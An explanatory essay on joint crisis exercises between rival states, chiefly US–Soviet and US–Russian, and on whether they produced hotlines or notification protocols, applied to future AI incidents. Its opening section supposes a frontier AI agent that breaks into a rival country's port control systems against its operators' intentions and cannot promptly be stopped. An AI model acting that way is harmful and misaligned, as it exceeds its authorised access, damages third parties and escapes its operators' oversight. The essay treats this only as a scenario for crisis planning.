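# Joint Crisis Simulations Between Rival States as Preparation for AI Incidents

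## What a joint crisis simulation is and how to tell whether it changed anything

In a joint crisis simulation, or joint exercise, people from two rival states work together through an invented international crisis, such as a nuclear accident, a cyberattack or an epidemic, and say at each stage what their own government would do. The participants may be serving officials, retired officers, scientists or scholars. Americans have held such exercises with Russian and with Chinese counterparts. The organisers usually hope for a lasting result, such as a direct link between the two capitals or a rule about who warns whom.

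AI incidents are a new subject for joint crisis simulations. An AI incident is any event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether by malfunction, misbehaviour or misuse. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, or an agent built on one. An agent is software that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each of them. Suppose a company in one country runs such an agent, and it breaks into the control systems of a rival country's ports and stops the cranes. The rival government sees the damage and network traffic leading back across the border. Within hours it may have to decide whether the other government ordered an attack, a criminal misused the agent, or the agent acted against its operators' intentions. The last case is a loss of control if the operators also cannot promptly stop the agent.

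An explanation from the other government would help, but the injured government would have reason to doubt it, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel for such cases, though they have not published its rules. Rehearsing the conversation beforehand might make it go better. Judging whether earlier rehearsals between rivals had this effect requires looking at the historical record and taking some care about what counts as an achievement.

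### How a tabletop exercise runs

The usual format is the tabletop exercise, a discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, without moving forces or touching live systems. The organisers write a scenario that leads the players to a decision. They split the players into teams, normally one for each government; American games traditionally call the home side blue and the adversary red. A separate control team runs the exercise. It releases pieces of new information, called injects, to force decisions, and it determines the results of the players' moves. In a debrief at the end, the teams compare what each of them meant with what the other understood.

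A declassified American plan shows the procedure in detail. In August 1961, days after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, invited senior officials to spend a weekend gaming the Berlin crisis. Nitze's *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (1961) called for a red and a blue team of four people each. In every round, both teams would write a "strategy" at the same time, setting out their immediate moves, the moves they expected from the adversary, and how they would respond to each. Because the two documents covered the main contingencies, the control team could play them against each other on paper and carry the story forward to a later date. It could also add events that neither side controlled, such as a decision by a third country. Red and blue would then receive separate versions of the updated story, since two governments in a real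 crisis would have different intelligence, and the next round would begin.

The four rounds took two days. After the fourth, each team received the full file of the other's strategies and the intelligence behind them. In a fifth session, all three teams, including control, separately judged the likely outcome. In a sixth, everyone met to discuss the whole experience.

The same method would suit the port case. The injured side might receive an inject reporting that the cranes are still failing an hour after the other government promised that the company had shut the agent down. The other side might read on its sheet that the company believes the shutdown worked. Both teams would then have to decide what to say, even though neither is lying.

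Control teams often try to make trouble. Thomas Schelling, the economist who helped devise the Berlin game, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH in 1986 that control teams in the early 1960s fed players a great deal of misinformation about their opponents to provoke aggressive moves. This rarely worked. Schelling had expected it to be easy to create crises that reached the brink of nuclear war, but he found that the players would hardly use nuclear weapons at all.

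### Joint exercises and one-sided games

A joint exercise differs from an ordinary war game in that the rival plays itself. In the 1961 plan, officials from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department filled both teams, so Americans played the Soviet side. Each team was to find the best strategy consistent with its side's objectives. The Americans playing the Soviets did not try to imitate real Soviet behaviour, because the game was meant to explore what each side could do rather than predict what it would do.

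Players can learn a good deal about the structure of a crisis from a game of this kind, but not what the rival fears, which of its officials would answer a message, or how a particular phrase would sound in translation. Schelling offered two explanations for the restraint in the games: senior American officials were cautious even at play, and they assumed the Soviets were similarly cautious. They could not check that assumption by playing against other Americans. The choice of players can also determine how a game ends. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of gaming at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much early work for the US military, describes political-military simulations that two RAND divisions ran in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back.

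A team's name is therefore weak evidence that an exercise was joint. The MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* page describes a 2025 game, Crisis 2030, in which 30 people from government, industry and academia formed four teams, one of them representing the Russian government. Whether the game was a joint exercise depends on whether Russians played on that team.

Joint exercises, like other contacts between rivals, come in three grades of officialdom:

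- Track 1 means talks between officials acting for their governments.
- Track 1.5 means talks between experts with some officials present unofficially.
- Track 2 means talks between non-officials only.

Officials in a Track 1 exercise can in principle go home and draft an agreement, but they also have the most to lose by showing how their government would behave under pressure. Track 2 participants can speculate more freely but cannot commit anyone. They can have an effect only through the people they brief afterwards or through their own later careers in government, which is much harder to document. The 1961 games don't fit either category because all the participants, many of them officials, worked for the same side.

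### Hotlines and notification protocols

A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments for use in a crisis, by voice or text. A notification protocol is an agreed set of rules on which events one state reports to the other, how fast, to whom and in what form. States can have a hotline without a notification protocol, as Washington and Moscow did at first. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) points out that the 1963 hotline agreement did not oblige either government to use the line and set no rigid procedure for using it. Taylor and Bean suspect this was a compromise, because both governments may have worried that owning and using a hotline would weaken deterrence. It was 1971 before a separate accidents agreement specified some of the events that called for a message.

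A protocol removes some discretion, though perhaps less than its drafters expect. Schelling recalled a game that Americans, British, French and Germans played together to test a new allied procedure, which divided a crisis into three stages and set out in advance what each stage required. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the main effect was to make the players argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. They used the same arguments in both disputes. A rule that obliged governments to report every "serious" AI incident would invite the same dispute over what counts as "serious".

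### The four-question test

Most people who attend a well-run exercise say afterwards that they found it useful. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes a distinction that helps here. In the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming*, a short film about its archive, Schneider separates the "inner game", which the players play, from the "outer game", meaning the reasons for holding it and its influence on the world afterwards. Judging a joint exercise means judging the outer game. The four-question test does so by asking:

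1. Did an instrument follow, such as a hotline, a notification protocol or another written commitment?
2. Do documents tie it to the exercise?
3. Would it have come anyway?
4. Did the two governments use it in a later crisis?

Outsiders can check whether a signed instrument followed a simulation, and the text remains after the officials who wrote it leave. Goodwill and better understanding may be real, but they fade when officials change jobs, and nobody can say when they began.

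An agreement that follows a simulation is weak evidence that the simulation influenced it, because diplomats negotiate all the time and some agreement will follow almost any meeting. Better evidence would be a negotiator's memorandum that cites the exercise, a draft clause that first appears in the exercise report, or a participant who later helped draft the agreement. An agreement supported by at least some of this evidence counts as a follow-on agreement.

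Even a documented link between an exercise and an agreement can mislead, because the two often have a common cause. After a scare, two governments are likely to hold an exercise and also to sign an agreement. They may well sign one without holding an exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022) records that Washington and Moscow agreed on a new de-escalation line early in the Ukraine war, when fear of a collision was reason enough. To judge whether an agreement would have come anyway, one needs to know what each government had proposed before the exercise. Organisers can make this much easier for later evaluators by recording both sides' positions beforehand.

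The last question is there because governments also create instruments for show. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, a study of the Cold War hotline and its successors, argues that since 1962 states have come to value hotlines more for prestige and less for their usefulness in a crisis. American officials have complained of Chinese hotlines that nobody answered. A hotline like that would still pass the other three questions.

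The test is hard to pass and can miss real effects. An exercise may have helped two officials trust each other in a crisis years later without leaving any written record. Secrecy makes this worse, since the relevant files may stay closed for decades. An exercise that fails the test may therefore still have had an effect that nobody has shown.

### The origins of the Moscow–Washington hotline

The 1963 hotline is a good case for the test because a popular story connects it to crisis gaming. Schelling ran games for the Kennedy administration, and the Harvard Gazette's *Thomas Schelling, game theory pioneer, 95* (2016) credits him with the idea of the hotline. An obituary in the Bangor Daily News, *Thomas C. Schelling, Nobel Prize-winning game theorist, dies at 95* (2016), is more careful, placing him "reportedly among" the government advisers who recommended it. Schelling's involvement in both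 the games and the hotline would not by itself show that the games produced the hotline.

The games themselves are fairly well documented. Nitze's list of proposed participants included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson and a young Henry Kissinger. The event was to have a cover title, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning", because news that Washington was gaming a war over Berlin could have done damage during the real crisis. The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), a catalogue entry for the surviving papers, dates one game to 8–11 September 1961 and another, at Camp David, to 29 September–1 October. According to Schneider, play ended close to the status quo, after some conventional fighting but no nuclear use, and both teams thought they had won.

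Nobody from the Soviet Union took part, so these were not joint exercises. The test still works for them, and applying it shows how much an appealing story can leave out.

On 20 June 1963, less than two years after the games, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed a memorandum establishing a "direct communications link". The memorandum provided for teletype terminals in the two capitals, a telegraph cable running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a back-up radio circuit through Tangier. Each government agreed to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The designers chose text over voice because, according to VOA, they wanted to speed up written communication and slow down spoken exchanges, in which a mistranslation could do harm.

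The documentary evidence tying the games to a direct line to Moscow is weak. Schneider says that players later talked about how much the Camp David experience had influenced them, and that they applied its lessons directly in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. That claim is about how they handled the crisis, not about a communications link. Schelling's own list of lessons in the WGBH interview is mostly military and doesn't include the lack of a line to Moscow. One lesson was that promptness often mattered more than scale: a platoon within 24 hours could do the work of a company within 72. In a memorial article, Samuelson (2017) repeats an anecdote Schelling enjoyed telling about two generals leaving the White House Situation Room during the Cuban crisis. One said they now knew how realistic Schelling's games were, and the other disagreed, saying they now knew how unrealistic the situation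 was.

Three accounts of the hotline's origin explain it without mentioning the games: Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), one by Taylor and Bean, and a State Department narrative reproduced as Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The games could still have contributed, but the case for that rests on a guess about what players felt. The 1961 design dwelt on how hard it is to read an enemy's intent from its behaviour and to convey one's own through military moves, and a player who had struggled with that for a weekend might well have wished for a telephone.

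People had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow before the Berlin games at Camp David. Miller dates the idea to 1958 at the latest, when it came up without success. In 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, published an open letter urging the American and Soviet leaders to set up a direct telephone line with interpreters standing by, "to prevent the possibility of an accidental war", as *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* quotes it. Early in 1961, months before the games, Schelling headed a committee on the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or surprise, and was amazed to learn that the White House and the Kremlin had no direct, secure connection. So even if Schelling's advocacy mattered a great deal, it began before the games.

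Both governments had also proposed something like a hotline before the missile crisis. The State Department narrative at Atomic Archive lists the steps. On 25 September 1961 President Kennedy presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations that would have had an international commission study risks including "failure of communication". That worry was already at least three years old, so the Berlin games may not have prompted the proposal, even though it came between the two of them. In April 1962 the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government as part of a draft disarmament treaty. In July, three months before the crisis, the Soviet Union put improved communications between leaders into its own draft. Neither proposal was adopted, because each was one clause in a scheme for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet government would not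 separate its clause from the rest.

The lack of a link then became dangerous during the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to pass through embassies. Coding, transmitting, decoding and translating them took time, and some arrived many hours late. At one point, Miller recounts, Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one reflected Moscow's intentions. On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a new working paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The United States again included a communications link, but this time said that governments could adopt the measures one by one. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. The two countries signed the agreement in June, and the teletypes began to run on 30 August.

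The idea of a hotline predated the crisis, and both governments had proposals on the table in 1962. The near-catastrophe that October separated this small, practical measure from a large and hopeless negotiation and gave both leaders a reason to want it at once. The hotline would therefore very probably have been set up without the 1961 war games. The games at most influenced how a few officials thought, and nobody has shown that this affected the agreement.

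Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages over the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 while they worked towards a ceasefire, and the State Department credits the link with preventing a misunderstanding over American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Miller views the exchange less favourably. The line was idle in the weeks when the war was building up, and it briefly made the crisis worse on 10 June, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn of a clash and a "grave catastrophe" if Israel did not stop within hours. President Lyndon Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Four years later, Kissinger and an aide sent a message over the hotline to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the India–Pakistan war. The line was more helpful in December 1984, according to RTÉ, when a message from Moscow kept Washington from misreading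 a stray Soviet missile, though historical evidence on that episode is thin.

Use in a crisis is therefore a minimum standard. It shows that leaders thought the channel was worth using, but judging whether it helped requires looking at what the messages said. This matters for an AI incident channel, because a government could use it to explain that an agent had escaped its operators' control, but also to threaten retaliation or to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction.

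### What research on exercises has measured

The largest body of research on whether exercises work comes from public health, where hospitals and agencies routinely rehearse epidemics and mass-casualty events, but it is less informative than its size suggests. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review from 2025, started with 353 search results and 86 more studies from a 2017 scoping review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues. It included 15 of the 118 papers that were read in full. One of the 15 drew lessons from 31 tabletop exercises that RAND researchers had developed with American state and local health departments. Its evidence was participants' self-evaluations, after-action reports, evaluation forms and debriefs. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* describes a separate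 search that started with 5,578 documents, of which 123 were read in full and 10 reported an evaluation of a health exercise.

Evaluators who measured anything mostly measured the participants. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes a study with a fairly complete set of tools: a knowledge test before and after the training, a checklist for observing skills during the exercise, and interviews. These can show that people learned something. Many evaluations only ask participants for their opinions. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* covers tabletop exercises on national pandemic planning in the Cook Islands, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mongolia. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of respondents agreed that they were now better prepared for a future emergency. They may have been right, but they answered straight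 after the exercise, with no emergency to compare their answers against.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, came closer to answering the fourth question of the test. They surveyed and interviewed healthcare staff who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing about how earlier exercises had affected their response. They did so because they saw limited evidence that exercises affect the response to real major incidents. Their method relies on what staff remembered and believed about their training, but it starts from a real event and works back to the rehearsal. Anyone evaluating a joint exercise could do the same after the next incident between the two states.

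Unlike rival states, hospital staff who rehearse together share an employer, or at least a government, and want the same outcome. An exercise between rivals can improve each team's skills without making the two teams more willing to tell each other the truth. The health studies measured knowledge, observed performance and confidence, not whether two governments signed an agreement or kept to it.

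War-game researchers have long debated a different question, which is what an observer can infer from how people play. According to the blog essay *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Schelling and two RAND colleagues, Robert Levine and William Jones, circulated papers on the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in 1964, and Levine thought the dispute current enough to republish them in 1991. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, used three gaming experiments to compare games with real crises on the quantity and quality of decisions and the escalation of violence. They presented the results as observations and judgments. They also thought such games could help military planners anticipate what decision-makers would need in a crisis, which is a claim about learning rather than diplomacy.

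The sponsors of the Berlin games had claimed even less for them. According to the paper that Nitze circulated, nobody should expect the game to predict outcomes or test policies, because it contained too many arbitrary elements and a single experience "could not prove much". The Hoover Institution's catalogue entry now describes the same game as designed to "test and analyze" how America should respond in Berlin, a small example of how claims for an exercise can grow afterwards.

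Part of the trouble is that many games leave no full public record. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider says that academic researchers publish the design and results of their games so that others can repeat them, while the Defense Department generally does not. Even in the archive, a full record of moves and the reasons for them tends to survive only where the control team included a stenographer. Without one, historians know how a game ended but little about why. An organiser who wants a joint exercise to count as evidence has to settle in advance who will take notes and whether both governments will let the notes be kept.

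Evaluations of Track 2 diplomacy have even less evidence to draw on. Its advocates have a strong theoretical case, support from experts and some favourable empirical evidence. In theory, relationships below the level of leaders keep information moving when the leaders stop speaking in public, because a middle-ranking official can still tell a counterpart what a president's statement meant. These relationships are hard to count, and people who agree to talk to a rival often already favoured an agreement. When one of them later helps write it, the dialogue may have changed that person's mind, or they may have held the same view beforehand.

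## Nuclear and military exercises between Washington and Moscow

When Americans gamed the Berlin crisis in 1961, they had to imagine their opponents. By the end of the 1990s, American and Russian officers were monitoring missile-warning data together in the same room, and a decade later their pilots were escorting the same aircraft. In nearly all of these joint events, the two militaries practised responding to a common danger, such as a computer fault, a hijacker or a third country's missiles. Very few were crisis simulations in which each side played its own government in a dispute with the other. The longest-lasting result of this period, a pair of message centres agreed in 1987, does not seem to have come from these exercises.

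### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, exchange written notices about missiles and other military matters around the clock. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces their history. Rose Gottemoeller led the American team that negotiated New START, the 2010 treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, so the paper is well informed but co-written by someone who relied on the centres.

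In 1983 a US Senate working group led by Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, proposed centres that would watch day and night for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. American and Soviet staff would also keep in touch during incidents of nuclear terrorism and discuss each other's doctrine and forces. That autumn Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and Moscow misread the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 as possible preparation for a real strike. In 1984 the Senate backed the proposal by 82 votes to 0.

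In 1982 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the Harvard Negotiation Project to study how the superpowers might restrain themselves in a crisis. William Ury interviewed American experts, visited Soviet ones and, with Richard Smoke, wrote a 1984 report for the government called *Beyond the Hotline*, which he then turned into a book for the public. According to a Los Angeles Times review of the book, Ury wanted American and Soviet staff to sit together in two rooms, one in Washington and one in Moscow, joined by a continuous teleconference. Technical experts in each room would authenticate information and advise the leaders.

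The available accounts do not mention a joint simulation, though one would have been a natural way to develop such a plan. The review describes interviews and visits. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon, 1986), which worked out the proposal in detail, drew on a working group of practitioners and academics. The U.S. State Department's short history, published with the text of the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, traces the initiative to consultations between the administration and Congress. At the signing, President Reagan thanked Congress, private groups and the two senators (Reagan Library, 1987).

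Blechman and Krepon wanted the centres' two staffs to prepare for crises together. The staffs would begin with routine exchanges and then work through possible nuclear threats from terrorists, so that they could cooperate if one occurred. Blechman and Krepon admitted that Moscow might use the centres to spread disinformation or collect intelligence, but thought that professional staff could manage the risk.

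Negotiators left this part out of the narrower agreement that the two governments signed on 15 September 1987, after informal meetings in Geneva in 1986 and formal rounds in January and May 1987. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for shrinking the plan, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports from the talks according to which the American delegation suggested various roles for the centres and the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

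The agreement has two protocols. One lists the notices that the parties must send. At first, these covered only missile launches already reportable under agreements of 1971 and 1972. The parties can add to the list whenever they conclude a new treaty, and they agree on the scope and format of each notice in advance. The other protocol required fax machines of the same make and model at both ends, two satellite circuits running at 4,800 bits per second, and encryption keys delivered through the embassies. Each side writes in its own language.

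Routine messages need very little judgement. When a treaty requires a notice, the sending centre transmits it in the agreed format. The American staff translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the agencies that need them. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as in effect preauthorised, because no senior official has to decide each time whether to contact the other government. Staff also test the line every two hours. If a government wants to say something that no format covers, it can send a free-text message under a clause on "good-will" communications.

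Almost all the messages are routine. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. In 2021 it handled 1,704 notices under New START and only two messages it classed as service or miscellaneous.

The State Department says the centres were never meant to manage crises, but Washington used its centre during one on 11 September 2001. American forces had gone on high alert, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the centre explaining the alert and adding, "This is not directed at Russia." Vladimir Putin was the first national leader to telephone President Bush and offer help. Moscow may well have understood the situation without the message, since the attacks were on television, but the centre gave Washington a working backup channel.

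In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar crews saw what appeared to be a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian centre, which is in the defence ministry, would have reached the right people. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if a warning about a runaway agent reached diplomats while a military cyber unit was still treating the intrusion as an attack. A control team can test for this by giving the message to only one desk and timing how long it takes to reach the others.

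### The Y2K watch and the Joint Data Exchange Center

In the late 1990s, many computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that some would fail when 1999 became 2000. A failure in a missile-warning system might blank a screen or produce a false alarm. The United States and Russia responded with the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, a temporary office at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. Officers from both countries watched live data there for missile launches, rather than working through an invented scenario.

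Political disputes nearly prevented the joint Y2K early warning centre. Planning began in the winter of 1998–99, but Russia deferred its participation during the Kosovo war, according to Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999). The two defence ministers signed a statement of intent in September 1999, and American officials put the cost at about $8 million. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* records that 18 Russian officers worked at the centre from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* gives the number as 19 on New Year's night, when the two governments were also arguing over the war in Chechnya.

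Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). Their data came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. If the data suggested a launch anywhere, the officers were to consult each other and report to Moscow over a secure telephone line. The Americans put the room near their main warning centre but outside it, so the Russians could see the information they needed without entering the centre that produced it.

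On 4 June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum to build a permanent version of the Colorado watch in Moscow, called the Joint Data Exchange Center. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) presented the center as building on the watch's success, which makes the memorandum look like a follow-on agreement.

The chronology weakens that claim. The memorandum, reproduced in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), is based on a joint statement by Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin on 2 September 1998, more than a year before any Russian officer arrived in Colorado. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* adds that in the mid-1990s experts had found advantages in combining the two countries' warning systems. Lieutenant Colonel Jon Wicklund, who wrote the temporary centre's operating procedures, told the Los Angeles Times while it was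 still running that talks on the permanent one could start within weeks. Although the commitment came earlier, the watch probably gave the negotiators a working model and some confidence.

The Moscow centre was already years overdue by 2004 and never opened. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) set a ten-year term, with five-year extensions if both sides agreed, so the first term ran out in 2010 with the centre still unopened. The temporary office, by contrast, had opened about three months after the defence ministers signed their statement. It was smaller and cheaper, and its deadline was a calendar date that neither government could move.

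### Missile defence exercises

In the 1990s the United States and Russia began joint exercises in theatre missile defence, which means protecting troops in a particular area from missile attack. The NATO–Russia Council, a forum for the alliance and Moscow, held five more from 2004 to 2012. Officers used computers to direct simulated defences against simulated missiles. In the scenario, NATO and Russia were coalition partners whose soldiers were under attack, so neither had to play the other's enemy.

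Russia and the NATO countries had built their missile defence systems to different standards, with different doctrines for engaging a target (NATO, 2004). Without coordination, two batteries might fire at the same missile, or each might leave it to the other. A joint working group therefore spent about a year writing an experimental concept of operations, which described how the two forces would work together. The first exercise tested this concept in Colorado Springs on 8–12 March, with more than sixty participants from ten NATO countries and Russia (NATO, 2004).

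Officers practised planning and coordination under the concept in the Netherlands the following March. DefenceTalk's *NATO and Russia to conduct joint theatre missile defence exercise* gives the number of participants as more than fifty. Russia hosted the next exercise at a defence ministry research centre in Moscow from 16 to 25 October 2006. NATO (2006) expected over sixty people from eleven of its member countries and eighty from Russia, and the stated purpose had changed from trying out the concept to validating it. The fourth exercise, which NATO (2008) announced for 16–25 January, took place at Ottobrunn, near Munich. IABG, the company that hosted it, reported that a German defence ministry officer praised the smooth cooperation, though a host's press report is unlikely to emphasise disagreements.

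The exercises stopped in August 2008, when Russia went to war with Georgia. NATO invited Russia to resume them at a summit in November 2010, and Army Technology (2011) reported a restart planned for early 2012. The fifth exercise took place in Ottobrunn from 26 to 30 March 2012 and had a broader scope than the earlier ones. According to NATO (2012), participants assessed options for missile defence in Europe, and their results were to inform a joint analysis of future cooperation.

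A summary of the draft after-action report, described by Inside Defense, found that the combined defences of NATO and Russia performed better when the two sides synchronised their operations in a single command centre. They never built one. The simulation could show that a shared centre would intercept more missiles, but not whether either side would trust the other with its defence, which was the issue that divided the governments.

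### Vigilant Eagle

Vigilant Eagle rehearsed the pursuit of a hijacked airliner between Alaska and the Russian Far East. The scenario resembles an AI incident more than most military exercises do, because something dangerous is heading from one country to the other and the government it came from does not control it. That government's fighters may be following closely, which could look like an attack unless the other government is told why they are there.

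American and Russian forces had earlier held a joint three-day exercise, the first according to *The hunt for Vigilant Eagle* (Clark), to establish clear ways of communicating in a real crisis. The live flights began in August 2010. *'Vigilant Eagle' tests NORAD, Russian response* (Humphreys, 2010) describes a Gulfstream jet that took off from Anchorage, standing in for a Boeing 757. Five minutes into the flight it sent an emergency signal, and an American F-22 fighter came up beside it.

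According to Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson's *Exercise to test U.S., Russian, Canadian hijack response* (2011), an agreement signed by the US and Russian presidents instructed NORAD and the Russian air force to hold a live flying exercise lasting up to five days. They repeated the exercise in August 2011. According to DVIDS's *NORAD, Russia Train to Confront Terrorist Hijackings* (2012), the 2012 exercise used computers instead of aircraft, with players at NORAD headquarters, a base in Alaska and two bases in Russia.

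Each side first had to detect the aircraft and send fighters to follow it. As the aircraft approached the other country's airspace, the first air force had to hand the escort over to the second. This was the hardest part because, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Vigilant Eagle continues closer U.S.-Russian cooperation*, the two used separate communications, command and air traffic control systems. The August 2013 exercise had two hijacked flights, one in each direction, so each air force had to hand over one escort and take over another. Defense One's *U.S., Russia, Canada partner in Joint Exercise Vigilant Eagle* (2013) describes this as the first successful escort handover in the series. Canadian fighters also took part for the first time that year.

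Major General André Viens, NORAD's Canadian director of operations, said that the series had developed and refined procedures for notification, coordination and handing over a hijacked aircraft (NORAD, 2013). These procedures are the best-documented product of any exercise in this group, because the people who ran the exercises named them and credited the exercises with producing them. But Viens was describing an exercise for which NORAD was responsible, and no real hijacking is known to have tested the procedures.

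Sources differ on the number of exercises. DVIDS calls the 2012 exercise the third of its kind, while Airforce Technology (2013) calls the 2013 exercise the fifth. The Moscow Times' *Russian and NORAD Forces Unite for Exercise* (2013) also counts five, starting from 2003. The larger figure probably includes an early exercise without live aircraft.

In November 2012, NATO and Russia held Vigilant Skies, a two-day exercise under directors from both sides, to test a system for exchanging information about air threats over Europe. TASS (2012) lists three areas: from Bodø in Norway to Murmansk, from Warsaw to Kaliningrad, and from Ankara to Rostov-on-Don.

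### Nuclear accidents and nuclear terrorism

From 3 to 5 August 2004, Russia let outsiders watch its annual nuclear-weapons accident exercise for the first time. The exercise, Avariya-2004 (from the Russian word for accident), took place near Olenegorsk in the Murmansk region. In the scenario described in NATO's *Nuclear weapons accident response exercise held in Murmansk region* (2004), terrorists attacked road and rail convoys to capture a nuclear weapon, and the guards had to hold them off until helicopters and armoured vehicles arrived. The weapons were replicas, and the organisers staged fires, explosions and a truck sunk in a river.

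*Russia Holds Nuclear Terror Drills* (Arms Control Association, 2004) reports that more than 1,000 Russian troops took part in the drill, along with police and other agencies, while 49 specialists and observers from 17 NATO countries watched. The visitors made no decisions, so this was not a joint exercise, but it still required Russia to show something sensitive. The defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which guards the country's nuclear weapons stores, organised the drill, and its officers showed an alliance that had once planned to fight them how they would protect a convoy.

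Britain returned the invitation on 14 and 15 September 2005, when Russian and NATO experts watched Senator 05, a British exercise on protecting nuclear convoys, at a military site near Edinburgh. NATO's *Protecting nuclear convoys* (2005) describes the visit as part of the developing cooperation with Russia. The exchange seems to have produced familiarity but no written commitment. Russia continued to hold its own exercises. The Barents Observer's *Nuclear emergency exercise in Murmansk Oblast* (2013) reports one with 2,000 people and 140 vehicles, the largest since 2004.

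In the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, the commitment came before the exercises, the reverse of the usual order. Putin and Bush announced the partnership in St Petersburg on 15 July 2006, and it grew to about 90 member countries, according to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*. The United States and Russia co-chaired it. Members used working groups and exercises to improve how they detect smuggled nuclear material, trace its origin and respond to an attack. The initiative was meant to spread these skills among many states, so its exercises provide little evidence of how Washington and Moscow would treat each other in a crisis.

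The event closest to a joint crisis simulation between the two countries involved young scholars. Stanford's CISAC, a research centre on international security, describes a forum at which separate American and Russian teams represented their own governments in a simulated crisis over Iran's nuclear programme. Experts from both countries had briefed them online in the weeks before. Although this was only a Track 2 exercise, it let each side argue for its own country's position, which the much larger military exercises avoided.

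### What ended in 2014 and 2022, and what still works

Supporters of technical cooperation often argue that the habits it builds outlast political quarrels. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, for example, say that the risk reduction centres have made messaging routine in both governments. The record before 2014 gives this argument some support. The Colorado watch went ahead during the dispute over Chechnya, and Viens said that nobody had discussed cancelling Vigilant Eagle in 2013, when Washington and Moscow were at odds over Syria and the American intelligence leaker Edward Snowden.

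Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 was a much more serious disruption, and it ended the military exercises. The Pentagon suspended exercises and other contacts with the Russian military in March, and NATO suspended practical cooperation on 1 April. Officers had been planning a more demanding Vigilant Eagle exercise for that summer. The missile defence exercises also ended, after a working group had spent a decade on a common way of operating.

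The nuclear terrorism initiative lasted longer. Its members agreed in Tokyo in 2017 to continue their working groups, still under American and Russian chairs, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Detection, Forensics Working Groups to Continue Exercises* (2017). Putin sent the members a supportive message in 2019. It is unclear whether the initiative's exercises continued after 2022.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped the wider strategic dialogue between the two governments. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Dialogue Remains Paused as Putin Wields Nuclear Threats* (2022) described it as still paused that summer. But the message centres kept working. Russia sent 891 New START notices in 2022, up from 677 the year before, and the United States sent 1,182, up from 1,027.

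Moscow suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending notices under the treaty. Washington kept sending its own voluntarily until June, hoping to persuade Russia to return. Both governments said they would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The habit of exchanging notices cannot explain why one kind stopped and the other continued, since both went through the same offices over the same line. Russia had decided to use the treaty as leverage over American support for Ukraine, and it had no comparable reason to let a missile test surprise Washington.

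Grajewski (2024), in *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order*, finds a similar pattern in Russia's wider conduct. After invading Ukraine, Russia strengthened its role in international nuclear institutions, although many observers had expected it to withdraw. It did so while disputing Western interpretations of the rules.

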